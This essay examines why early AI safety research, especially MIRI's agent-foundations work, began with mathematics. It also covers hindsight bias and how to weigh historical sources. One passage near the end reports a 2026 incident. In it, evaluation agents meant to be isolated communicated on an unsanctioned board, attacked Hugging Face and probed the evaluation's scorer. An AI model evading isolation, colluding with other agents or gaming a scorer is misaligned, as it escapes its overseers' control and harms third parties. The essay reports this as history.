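# Early AI safety strategy: records from the time against later memories

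## The dispute over why AI safety began with theory

AI safety research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that does what people intend and does not cause serious harm. Between 2000 and 2018, it grew from one small nonprofit's project and a few mailing lists into a field with teams inside large AI companies. For much of that period, its best-known work was mathematical. Researchers wrote proofs and posed puzzles about idealized reasoning agents, and ran few experiments on the machine learning systems of the time. This approach was theory-first, meaning that it started with mathematics and concepts and left experiments on existing learning systems for later.

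Large language models then became powerful without much help from that mathematics, and since 2022 participants and critics have argued over why the field started where it did. Some think the early researchers had good reasons for starting there, and others think it was a serious mistake. The two sides also disagree about what those researchers believed at the time, which can sometimes be checked against documents.

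### The parties

People argue most about the choices of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. In its early writings, MIRI hoped for what it called Friendly AI, a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity.

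Much of the argument, then and now, has taken place on LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. In his 2026 series *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later OpenAI, writes that its first members came from transhumanist mailing lists and economics blogs. The forum is the main archive of the period because its posts and comments carry dates.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, became active in the field around the mid-2010s and soon dominated its funding. Around the same time, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike, began running safety experiments on learning systems. The camps overlapped; Christiano, for example, had written several papers in MIRI's mathematical style before he turned to experiments.

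The main events run as follows.

- 2000: Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute.
- 2001: Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI*.
- 2009: LessWrong opens.
- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind.
- 2012: A deep neural network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
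- July 2015: MIRI publishes a long defence of its mathematical approach.
- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launch OpenAI.
- 2016: Amodei and co-authors publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of safety problems for machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy makes its first grant to MIRI.
- 2017: OpenAI and DeepMind researchers train simple agents on human judgements of their behaviour.
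- 2018: MIRI announces that it will keep most of its new research private.
- About 2022: MIRI turns from technical research to public warnings.

### Idealized agents and learning systems

MIRI's mathematical research on idealized reasoning and decision-making agents is known as agent foundations. Open Philanthropy called much of it "highly reliable agent design". *Agent foundations*, written by a practitioner, explains that the field studies a real phenomenon, agents, using almost entirely mathematical methods. This puzzles outsiders, who expect the study of real phenomena to require observation.

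In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), for example, Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, asked how one would program a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. With that much computing power, some problems become easy in principle. If the machine receives a numerical score from its environment, it can take every possible program up to some length, discard those that don't reproduce its observations so far, give the simpler remaining programs more weight, and choose the actions they predict will score highest. This method doesn't require knowing what goes on inside any of those programs.

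The recipe fails for diamond because the machine receives no score for diamond. It would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the bonds between them. It would also have to keep finding them after its physics improved and the model contained protons and electrons instead of atoms. In 2015 nobody knew how to write that program, even with unlimited computing power, and Soares wanted MIRI to work on problems of this sort. He chose them by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler.

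Another of MIRI's problems, the "Löbian obstacle", comes from logic and can be studied for years without using a neural network. Löb's theorem concerns any formal system *T* strong enough to do arithmetic. If *T* proves the statement "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* already proves *P*. So a consistent *T* cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This creates a problem for an AI that reasons in *T* and is designing a successor that also reasons in *T*. The AI cannot prove that everything its successor proves will be true, so it has no general assurance that the successor's actions will be safe.

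Experimental safety research studies systems that already exist. In a typical method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a system's outputs, a second model is trained to predict which output they will prefer, and the first system is trained to produce outputs with high predicted approval. According to *What just happened?*, this work began with simple behaviours in toy environments and moved on to language models. Anyone with the hardware can check the results, but the theorists doubted that they would carry over to much more capable machines. The theorists' own theorems about ideal agents apply to every machine that meets their assumptions, but people may never build such a machine.

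### Five explanations

The simplest explanation for why AI safety began with theory is that researchers had nothing suitable to experiment on. In a 2015 post, MIRI called the task daunting partly because there were no smarter-than-human machines to work with yet. A stronger version, which *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) summarizes in order to reject, is that experiments on a machine with general intelligence would be unsafe, perhaps for decades, so researchers must solve the problem beforehand by reasoning alone. Both versions concern very capable machines, but ordinary learning systems were plentiful by 2015, so the explanation also depends on the premise that researchers could learn little from those systems about their successors.

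Defenders of theory often add a second explanation to that premise, which is that safety needs foundations that experiments cannot provide. Soares's evidence was a 2002 study by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search found a solution without the capacitors that human engineers would use. The circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Soares argued that if Bird and Layzell had tested their method only in a simulation without radio waves, they would never have seen the potential for this failure. He concluded that testing is essential but not sufficient, and that with superintelligent machines people must also understand why the search finds the solutions it does. He offered chess as a precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no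 machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play it perfectly in principle, and a practical program beat the world champion forty-six years later.

The circuit example supports experiment as well as theory, since Bird and Layzell discovered the radio trick by building the circuit and watching it. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* similarly argues that most fields have failed dismally to make progress without a steady supply of new observations. Soares had counterexamples (Turing and Church on computation, Kolmogorov on probability), but it is fair to ask him how typical they are.

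A third explanation is that the theorists planned to build the AI themselves. Wei Dai, an early LessWrong member and a long-standing critic of the idea, says in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (late 2025) that MIRI had such a plan as of about 2013. If he is right, theory came first because people who intend to write the program need to know what to write, and because they can choose a design that suits proofs.

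The fourth view, less flattering to the theorists, is that they misjudged neural networks. They expected advanced AI to come from designs that its makers understood, so they prepared for a kind of machine that never arrived. If so, many others made the same mistake. Ngo recalls that when Leike argued at DeepMind in 2019 that human-level AI might be about six years off, almost nobody there except Legg was sympathetic. The theorists had noticed deep learning, however. Soares wrote in 2015 that researchers were advancing neural networks without theories to explain why they worked so well, and he took this as a reason to do more theory.

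Finally, AI safety may have begun with theory because theory suited its founders' tastes and skills. MIRI said in 2015 that it chose researchers for their ability in mathematics and computer science. One early contributor, whose work underlies a well-known result on cooperation between programs that can read each other's source code, commented under *What just happened?* that he regards agent foundations as "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. He sees little connection between it and the AI systems now under development. However, he speaks only for himself, and the comment dates from 2026. MIRI's hiring does not settle the question either, because the focus on theory could have been either a cause or a result of employing mathematicians.

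Several of these explanations can be true at once. Someone who enjoys logic may sincerely believe that safety requires it and also be wrong about neural networks.

### Memories that do not agree

People disagree about the facts as well as how to interpret them. In *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety*, David Manheim (2023) wrote that a decade earlier AI safety had been "nearly synonymous with obscure mathematical investigations of hypothetical agentic systems". He was defending such work, so he had no obvious motive to make it sound obscure.

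In the same year, a reader of LessWrong with at least ten years on the forum asked *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023). The post was about public outreach, but the writer recalled in passing that LessWrong and MIRI had been "the beginning and end" of "nuts and bolts ML researcher" work on alignment for nearly two decades. ML stands for machine learning, so this appears to be the opposite of Manheim's picture. Perhaps the writer loosely meant "technical work, as opposed to publicity". The writer also admits to having mostly watched the field from a distance. But newcomers who read only one of the two sentences would come away with confident and quite different ideas of MIRI's daily work, depending on which one they read.

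Looking back in an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. But a commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* remarked that Yudkowsky did not yet believe in the danger in 2000. A commenter on Ngo's series wrote that by 2010 Yudkowsky had turned from hastening AI to the theory of making it friendly, but the organization around him had not. The contributor who liked the mathematics remembers joining the Singularity Institute for decision theory, finding less of it than he had hoped, and being overwhelmed by emails about saving the world. None of these statements is decisive. The first commenter says that he was not around at the time, and the fundraising page summarizes twenty-two years in a sentence. Still, if the commenters are right, "AI safety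 began with theory" is too simple a description of the first decade.

Wei Dai had to withdraw his post to look for supporting evidence and to reword his central claim after other members questioned it. He observed that something everyone on LessWrong knew twelve years earlier had become hard to prove.

### Records and testimony

The dispute draws on two kinds of evidence. A contemporaneous record is a document written during the events it describes, before anyone knew the outcome. Later testimony is a participant's account of past beliefs, reasons or events, given after the outcome was known.

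Soares's post of July 2015 is a record from the time. He wrote it before OpenAI existed, so he could not have shaped his reasons to fit the later success of language models. The post shows that MIRI was already giving those reasons in 2015. It may not be a full or candid account, because MIRI published it during its summer fundraiser to explain itself to possible donors, and an organization in that position will put forward its most respectable reasons.

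In a reply to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a commenter recalls talking to Yudkowsky beside his poster at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. The commenter asked whether an AI would rebel against constraints, as teenagers do. As the commenter remembers it, Yudkowsky replied that this was why one should avoid a human-like AI and invent a different architecture about which one could prove things. If accurate, the exchange supports the third explanation and perhaps the fourth, and there is probably no other record of it. But the commenter wrote it down twelve years later, after watching human-like language models succeed and provable designs fail to appear. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more foreseeable than it was, can distort a memory like this even when the person is honest.

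### Why the answer matters now

The argument for mathematics over testing still attracts funding. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, made the case for one of the first funding areas of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple argued that powerful AI may exploit situations beyond human comprehension, so the usual empirical tests will not be reliable enough to certify it, and that mathematical proof is a neglected alternative. Soares had made much the same argument eight years earlier. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, reported that ARIA was spending £59 million on a programme to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to limit the risks from other AI systems. Baez also reported that fifty category theorists and software engineers had gathered in Bristol to work on it. In August 2026 ARIA moved the funding area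 into a broader one.

The lesson a funder should draw from early researchers' choice of theory depends on why they made it. If they chose theory because they had no systems to study, that reason has largely lapsed and experiments deserve the money. If they chose it because tests can't reveal what a superintelligent machine will do, the reason is as strong or weak as it was then, and better test results on today's models do little to weaken it. If the mathematics was preparation for a machine that MIRI meant to build, its usefulness for neural networks that other people build needs a separate argument, which Manheim and Ngo both try to give. If they chose theory because they misjudged neural networks, that counts against their forecasts more than their theorems. And if they simply preferred theory, their early concentration on it is weak evidence about the merits of either method, and a young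 researcher should not treat it as the considered judgment of the people who had thought about the problem longest.

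## How hindsight and self-interest change later accounts

Several of the early researchers have publicly explained since 2022 why they chose theory, but by then they knew about ChatGPT. Psychologists have spent fifty years measuring how knowing an outcome changes people's accounts of what they used to think. The effect is modest on average but hard to avoid, even for people with no reason to lie.

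### Judging a war after learning who won

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced the standard tests in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students in Israel a short passage about an event they probably did not know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four read a false one. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been.

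Fischhoff ran the test six times with four different events, which gave him 24 comparisons. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more probable than students who had read only the passage. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. In the run with the largest difference, 23.4 points, students who were not told an outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while those who had read of a British victory put it at 57.2%. The reported outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. Compared with students who were not told the result, those told that the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses, while those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it slightly less.

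It can be reasonable to raise an estimate after learning the result, since a British victory is some evidence that the British had been strong. So Fischhoff asked a second set of students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. The average difference was still 9.2 points. When he asked a third set to guess the answers of other students who did not know, the difference was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8. The third task is roughly what a critic does today when judging what MIRI should have seen in 2010.

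Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, succeeded and found a larger effect than most of the literature. The other two failed, but both also studied depressive symptoms, and their titles are so similar that they may come from one project.

Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, give a better idea of the size of hindsight bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and reported a correlation of 0.17, which they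 called small. That is about 0.35 standard deviations when the two groups are equal in size. An effect of this size is a reason to allow for a slight shift in memories toward the known outcome, but it is far too weak to justify dismissing any particular memory.

### Misremembered forecasts

Fischhoff's students were judging other people's wars, whereas participants in the dispute over AI safety are mostly recalling their own beliefs. Fischhoff and Beyth tested that kind of recall directly in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974; published in a journal in 1975). In 1972 they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible results of President Nixon's trip to China, such as his meeting Mao at least once, and fifteen of his trip to the Soviet Union, such as an agreement on a joint space programme. Weeks or months after each trip, without warning, they asked the same students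 to recall their original estimates, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten.

About three quarters of the students remembered, on balance, giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. That share seemed to rise with delay, from 67% after two weeks to 84% after three to six months, although the difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. People arguing about MIRI are often recalling what they thought ten or twenty years ago.

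For events that students believed had not happened, only 57% leaned the expected way, which could be chance. Fischhoff and Beyth had not expected this difference and suggested that people may barely notice reports of things that did not occur. If the same holds in AI safety, a memory of having expected neural networks to succeed, as they did, deserves more suspicion than a memory of having doubted that anyone would build a provably safe design, which nobody has done.

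The students had little at stake, but Philip Tetlock studied experts whose reputations rested on their judgement. Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* describes how, for almost twenty years, Tetlock asked them to divide ten points among three possible outcomes of a political or economic event, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's New Yorker review of Tetlock's book, reports that the experts routinely misremembered how probable they had thought an event was once it had happened. Tetlock could tell because he had kept their answers. No such numbers exist for most claims about what AI researchers believed in 2005.

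Memories of conversations are also hard to check, because usually nobody records them. Richard Nixon, however, recorded his meetings. John Dean, his former White House counsel, testified about some of them to the Senate's Watergate committee in 1973 without knowing that tapes existed. His detail impressed people. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) quote him describing how Nixon rolled his chair back from his desk and leaned towards an aide before saying that a million dollars would be no problem. When the tapes came out, the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared them with Dean's testimony about two meetings. According to *Beware memory scholars citing case studies* (2016), one of these meetings had taken place only nine months before the hearing.

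Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, found that Dean got a great deal wrong and tended to remember his own part as more central than it was. Dean was poor at recalling even the gist of what people had said, except where he had rehearsed it beforehand or the participants had repeated it often. But his account was basically accurate at a broader level, since there had been a cover-up and Nixon had known about it.

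Neisser's result helps in interpreting the 2023 comment about what Yudkowsky said beside his conference poster in 2011. After twelve years, the commenter's wording is very weak evidence of Yudkowsky's exact words. But if Yudkowsky often argued for provable designs at the time, the commenter could easily have the general position right while misremembering the occasion. One case cannot establish how memory works in general, and Dean was under unusual pressure. Still, it is hard to find another witness whose private conversations researchers could check against tapes.

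### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

People use "hindsight bias" for several things that can occur separately. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes three. A person may misremember what they believed ("I said it would happen"), believe the outcome was inevitable ("It had to happen"), or believe they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen").

People's memories of what they expected do not always change in the same direction as their judgements of how foreseeable or inevitable the outcome was. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their expectations shifted 7.2 points towards the outcome they had learned. Over the same interval, their ratings of how foreseeable and how inevitable it was fell by 12.6 and 8.5 points. They came to see the outcome as less predictable, yet remembered their own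 expectations as closer to it than they had been. A researcher who sincerely says that nobody could have foreseen large language models may therefore still misremember what he expected in 2012.

Each belief also needs a different check. A theorist's claim that "I always thought neural networks might get there first" can be checked against dated posts. "Theory was bound to fail" is a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances, so posts from 2010 can't settle it, though they may show how many alternatives people then took seriously. "Anyone could have seen deep learning coming" can be compared with what informed people were forecasting beforehand.

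Histories are most likely to encourage the form of hindsight bias that makes an outcome seem inevitable. According to Roese and Vohs, the better the story people can tell about an outcome, the more inevitable it seems, and people tend to settle on one cause when looking back, though they would expect many when looking forward. Meuer (2022) notes that hindsight bias also appears in written work such as Wikipedia articles. A newcomer can therefore absorb it from a history without having lived through the events.

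### What reduces the bias

Asking people to ignore what they knew did little to reduce hindsight bias, taking less than two points off Fischhoff's average difference. The theorists knew about the bias, since Yudkowsky described the Gurkha experiment in a 2007 blog post, *Hindsight bias*. (A commenter later looked for the experiment in the cited paper and could not find it.) But knowing about the bias may not protect people from it. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, participants' memories of their earlier confidence shifted towards their actual performance by 0.36 standard deviations, and training people to judge their own performance did not reduce the shift. Expertise is not a reliable defence either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly,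 found no relation between expertise and bias.

The method with the best record for reducing hindsight bias is to have people explain how things could have gone differently. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Giving a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been right reduced the physicians' bias but did not eliminate it. Two or three alternatives work best, because people who try to think of ten find it hard and take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were never plausible. An interviewer could ask an early MIRI researcher how theory might have paid off. For example, progress in machine learning might have stalled in 2013, or a design that people could write down and analyse might have overtaken neural networks.

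The order of questions can also reduce hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judged an outcome's probability both with hindsight and as if they didn't know the outcome. Two weeks later, when trying to ignore what they knew, those who had made the hindsight judgement last put the probability of the true outcome at 63%, compared with 54% for those who had made it first. Nine points is a large difference in this field, but the study was controlled and the delay was only two weeks, while most people in the AI safety dispute have been thinking about the outcome for years.

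Writing a prediction down in advance lets other people check it later, but it may not protect the person who made it from hindsight bias. Scientists often record their plans before they see the data, which is called preregistration. Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, in *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, tested whether this reduces the bias and found no relationship. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that among the study's 351 conference poster presenters, the correlation between preregistering and finding one's results unsurprising was −0.01. Blank and colleagues said the result surprised them, and concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. However, they measured how expected the results seemed and did not compare the presenters' memories with their earlier forecasts.

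### Which account flatters whom

People can make the mistakes described so far without any motive. But each group in this dispute also has a motive to favor one version of the history.

The most flattering account of the theorists is that they saw the danger first, deliberately chose the deepest problem and ran out of time. MIRI's 2025 appeal for donations fits this account. Its summary of the years since 2000 leaves little room for the early period when, according to one commenter, Yudkowsky did not yet believe in the danger. By contrast, one early contributor now calls agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field. He is speaking against his own interest, because this lowers the value of his best-known work.

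A history in which theory could never have worked and progress began when people started testing real systems flatters advocates of experiments. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* relies on such a history when it appeals to the record of other fields. Its reading of that record may well be right, but it also favors the experimenters' own method. By contrast, Ngo's memory of how DeepMind received Leike's short timeline in 2019 makes Ngo's own former employer, one of the leading experimental labs, look slow to see what was coming, though it flatters Leike, who was himself an experimenter. Ngo also admits more plainly to mistakes of his own.

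Funders want to have found a good cause that others overlooked. Dalrymple's case for ARIA's funding area rested partly on the neglect of mathematical proof, and a funder's money is more valuable in a neglected field. MIRI had been asking donors to fund mathematics for years by then, but much of that mathematics had a different purpose, so it may still be fair to call proof neglected. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute in 2012, and in 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of risks from advanced AI. Admitting a mistake went against his interest, but the admission also explained why his organization now spent money on the problem.

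Outside critics look better if the mistake was obvious at the time. In 2023, a LessWrong reader asked why the community was "so unprepared for this moment", which assumes that it could have seen the moment coming and prepared. The reader admitted to having mostly watched from a distance, which weakens the criticism but makes the reader easier to trust. Wei Dai, who criticized MIRI from inside the forum, went further by withdrawing and rewording his own post.

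Psychologists have found a similar division elsewhere. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who were in control when something went badly tend to say they could not have foreseen it, because this excuses them, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen, because this makes them look clever. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence says that intelligence analysts overrate their past judgements, that other people underrate them, and that self-interest does not fully explain either error. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also thought hindsight bias might come mainly from how people process information. A theorist and a critic who disagree about 2010 may therefore both be sincere.

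### Why a motive does not refute an account

A motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false. MIRI wanted donations, but its stated reasons for choosing theory could still be true. When a critic says that the theorists could have foreseen deep learning and a theorist says that they could not, one of them must be right, even if both have reputations to protect.

Testimony is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to give it even if it is false. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI chose theory for the reason it gave. Suppose also that MIRI would give this reason 95% of the time if it were true, and 80% of the time if it were false, because the reason appeals to donors. Hearing the reason moves the odds from 1:1 to 95:80, or from 50% to about 54%, so the statement is very weak evidence for the claim but does not make it less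 likely.

If someone would volunteer an admission 10% of the time when it is true and 1% of the time when it is false, hearing it raises the probability that it is true from 50% to about 91%. Lawyers and historians value statements against interest for this reason. But the 1% figure is probably too low in practice, because people often gain from confessing. A writer who admits an old error gets credit for candour, and someone who has changed camps has an interest in supporting the new one.

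Hindsight can distort even admissions that go against the speaker's interest. Fischhoff describes a decision maker who has been caught unprepared and tries to work out where he went wrong. Because the event now seems to have been likely, he blames himself for not acting on what he thinks he knew. An early researcher who says "we should have seen deep learning coming" is speaking against his interest, but he may also be showing the bias that Fischhoff measured. Admissions about facts, such as what someone worked on or whom they argued with, are safer to trust than admissions about what they ought to have known. Self-serving testimony can also be right about what matters most, as Dean's was about the cover-up even though he exaggerated his own importance.

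### An outcome that is not yet settled

All of this assumes that people know the outcome, as they do for the Gurkha war. Participants in AI safety know only how things look at the moment, and that has changed since the dispute began.

In 2023, GPT-4 mostly did what people asked and seemed to understand what they meant. This made the early theorists look wrong to many readers, and Matthew Barnett used it to argue that specifying human values had turned out to be easier than they had claimed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR thought they seemed mainly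 interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked. Their behavior sounds much more like what the theorists had warned about than GPT-4's did.

Neither event settles whether the theorists or the advocates of experiments were right. The theorists' main claims concerned machines far more capable than GPT-4, so its good behaviour was weak evidence against them. An advocate of experiments could fairly point out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trained neural networks, and that people learned what they had done by examining their behaviour. But each event seems conclusive while it is recent, and that impression may be enough to change later accounts. The students in Fischhoff's study shifted their estimates towards outcomes that had never happened, as long as they believed those outcomes were real.

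Whether the theorists were right is also a separate question from whether they were reasonable. *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* quotes a discussion of American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion. It is easy to see that the agencies' conclusion was incorrect but hard to judge whether it was reasonable, so people answer the first question and believe they have answered the second. In AI safety, people do not yet agree even on whether the theorists were right. Someone who thought in 2023 that the theorists had been refuted, and were therefore foolish, would have to reconsider that judgment in 2026, although the theorists' choices in 2005 had not changed.

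The date of an account therefore matters even when all the accounts were written after the events. Manheim and the reader who called the community unprepared wrote in 2023, when the news favoured one verdict, and someone writing now has the break-in fresh in mind. If someone described the early years both before and after July 2026, the two versions are worth comparing. If they differ and no new document turned up in between, the news probably changed the person's memory.

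## Which documents can test which claims

Readers can check many later accounts against documents from the time, but some kinds of claim are far easier to settle this way than others. For example, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai writes that MIRI gave up its plan mainly because of new evidence about how hard the technical problem was. To check this, a reader has to find out whether and when MIRI dropped such a plan, what reason it gave, and whether that was the real reason. Wei Dai also argues that the plan was bad even without the new evidence. This raises the harder question of whether MIRI would have kept the plan if the technical problem had looked easier.

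### Four kinds of claim

The easiest claims to check are about what happened and when. For example, MIRI's dated announcement is enough to prove that it said in 2018 it would keep most of its new research private.

Claims about the reasons a person or organization stated for a decision are nearly as easy to test. Soares's July 2015 post shows which reasons MIRI gave for theory, even if he had others he didn't share. But people give different reasons to different audiences, so it helps to find more than one statement.

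The operative cause of a decision is the factor without which the decision would have been different, whether or not anyone stated it. A single document will rarely prove it, because even the people who made the decision may not know it. One useful check is what they did once their stated reason no longer applied. If MIRI worked on theory only because it had no suitable systems to experiment on, it should have moved towards experiments as more capable systems appeared. If its staff preferred mathematics, they would probably have carried on with theory and given another reason.

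The hardest claims to test are about what would have happened otherwise. Every claim about an operative cause includes a small claim of this kind, that the decision would have been different without that cause. People arguing about MIRI often make much larger ones, such as that the field would be years ahead if MIRI had begun with experiments. Documents can show whether anyone proposed this at the time and how similar groups fared when they tried it, but not what would have happened if MIRI had done it.

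Evidence for one kind of claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The 2015 post proves only what MIRI said about why it chose theory, but a defender may quote it as proof of the actual reason. A critic may show that MIRI's stated reason was self-serving and conclude that experiments would have worked better, which does not follow.

### What each kind of source can settle

Forum posts and comments are the best evidence of what people argued and which objections they had a chance to read. They are weaker evidence of what a group believed, because people often comment when they disagree, and an employee's comment is not necessarily the employer's policy. For the years before LessWrong opened in 2009, mailing list archives are the nearest equivalent. Subscribers to those lists shared many assumptions, and people rarely write down what all their readers take for granted. That may be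 partly why Wei Dai found it so hard to document something he thought everyone had known.

A research agenda can establish which problems an organization said it would work on, and usually the reasons it gave. But it is only a plan, and it may also have been written to attract recruits. To learn what researchers did, a reader has to compare the agenda with their later papers and the people the organization hired.

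Fundraising posts are good evidence of the reasons an organization gave, but not of what drove its decisions. In a post from about 2016, MIRI told donors that it was relatively pessimistic about making advanced AI safe without new methods "more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning techniques". MIRI added that this was only one source of its disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers. The post shows that MIRI was giving this reason by then, but not how much the reason mattered inside the organization.

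Transcripts of conversations tend to be less polished. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky says that civilization does not seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". His strategy was to gather people who could map the theoretical problems and to find the money to pay them. The transcript is a far more reliable record of his words than a memory would be, but he was talking to Karnofsky, a possible funder, which may have influenced what he said. It is also unclear whether "do it" meant solving the theory or building the AI.

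Grant writeups give the funder's stated reasons and sometimes its doubts, though funders write them partly for the public. MIRI's annual reviews can establish which papers it published, whom it hired and which workshops it held. But the staff wrote each review after the year had ended, when they knew which projects had gone well and could give those more space.

An outsider's annual review is a useful check on an organization's own. Each year from 2016 to 2021, Larks, an author on the Effective Altruism Forum, surveyed AI safety research and compared each organization's output with its budget. In one of the earlier reviews, Larks called MIRI's work a "long-shot bet" on its particular view of the situation, but thought MIRI nearly irreplaceable if that view was right. The review is good evidence of how a well-read donor saw MIRI before language models became famous. It can't establish why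 MIRI's staff chose their problems, because Larks was judging from the outside.

The reviews have other limits. Larks admitted to weighing the organizations subjectively. A reviewer also has little to judge when an organization keeps its results private, which became a problem with MIRI after 2018. Larks's stated reasons for ending the series included a lack of time and many conflicts of interest. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a later survey by Gavin, was not mainly meant to direct donations, so differences between it and Larks's reviews may reflect their different purposes rather than a change in the field.

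Tax filings are the best source on money. American nonprofits report their income, spending and officers' pay every year, and lying on the form is a crime. The forms also include a mission statement, but organizations can copy the same wording from year to year, even after their focus changes. By its own later account, MIRI began by trying to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and shifted its focus around 2003, but its forms kept the original mission, to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, until 2006.

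Private email can show what people told colleagues when they did not expect donors or critics to read it. Outsiders usually see it only when someone has a reason to release it, so the selection can be misleading even if every email is genuine. During their legal dispute, for example, Elon Musk and OpenAI each published emails from the company's early years that supported their own side.

An interview from 2010 about MIRI's plans is a record, while one from 2026 about the same plans is later testimony.

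### Dates and altered texts

A LessWrong post may contain text newer than its date, because authors can edit posts after publishing them. Gavin told readers in advance that the authors would correct the survey as people pointed out mistakes. Such corrections make the survey more accurate but worse as evidence of what its authors believed when they published it. LessWrong also hosts posts dated before it opened, because Yudkowsky's earlier blog posts were moved there.

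Web archives store dated copies of pages. If the Internet Archive copied a page in March 2012, the text existed by then, but it could be much older. If two copies of a page differ, the page was edited between their dates, which may be a year or more apart. A video can also be older than its upload date. One video of Yudkowsky explaining the Singularity Institute's mission was uploaded in 2011, but the LessWrong member who shared it years later did not know when it was recorded.

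Wiki pages compiled later are secondary sources, even when participants in the events wrote them. They are useful mainly for their links to older documents. AI-written timelines are also secondary, and they can turn an uncertain memory into a firm date.

One participant in the 2025 argument over MIRI's plan asked Perplexity, an AI search service, when the plan had changed. Perplexity's first report put the earliest strong evidence of a switch to a more limited kind of AI in November 2017, when MIRI published a strategy update. Asked to look further, Perplexity gave 9 June 2015 as the idea's "specific origin date" and called the evidence a smoking gun. The evidence was the creation date of a wiki page by Yudkowsky, which he had updated in March 2017. The creation date shows that he had started the page by June 2015, but not when he first had the idea or whether the wording on the page was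 already there in 2015.

Perplexity also listed 2016 as the year MIRI's staff reached a consensus on the new plan. The date came at least partly from a later comment by someone who thought the switch had happened around 2016 but said he was not confident of the date. The timeline left out his doubt. It was still useful because it led readers to documents they could check, but it added no evidence of its own. A historian who counted both the comment and the timeline as evidence would be counting one person's memory twice.

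### Four tests as likelihood ratios

Political scientists face the same problem when they try to explain a single event, such as a government's decision not to use nuclear weapons. They use a method called process tracing, in which they examine evidence from inside the case to choose between rival explanations. The method traditionally has four tests, which differ in how much a reader learns from finding a piece of evidence and how much from not finding it.

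The strength of a test depends on two probabilities, the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true and the chance of finding it if a rival claim is true. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds on the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

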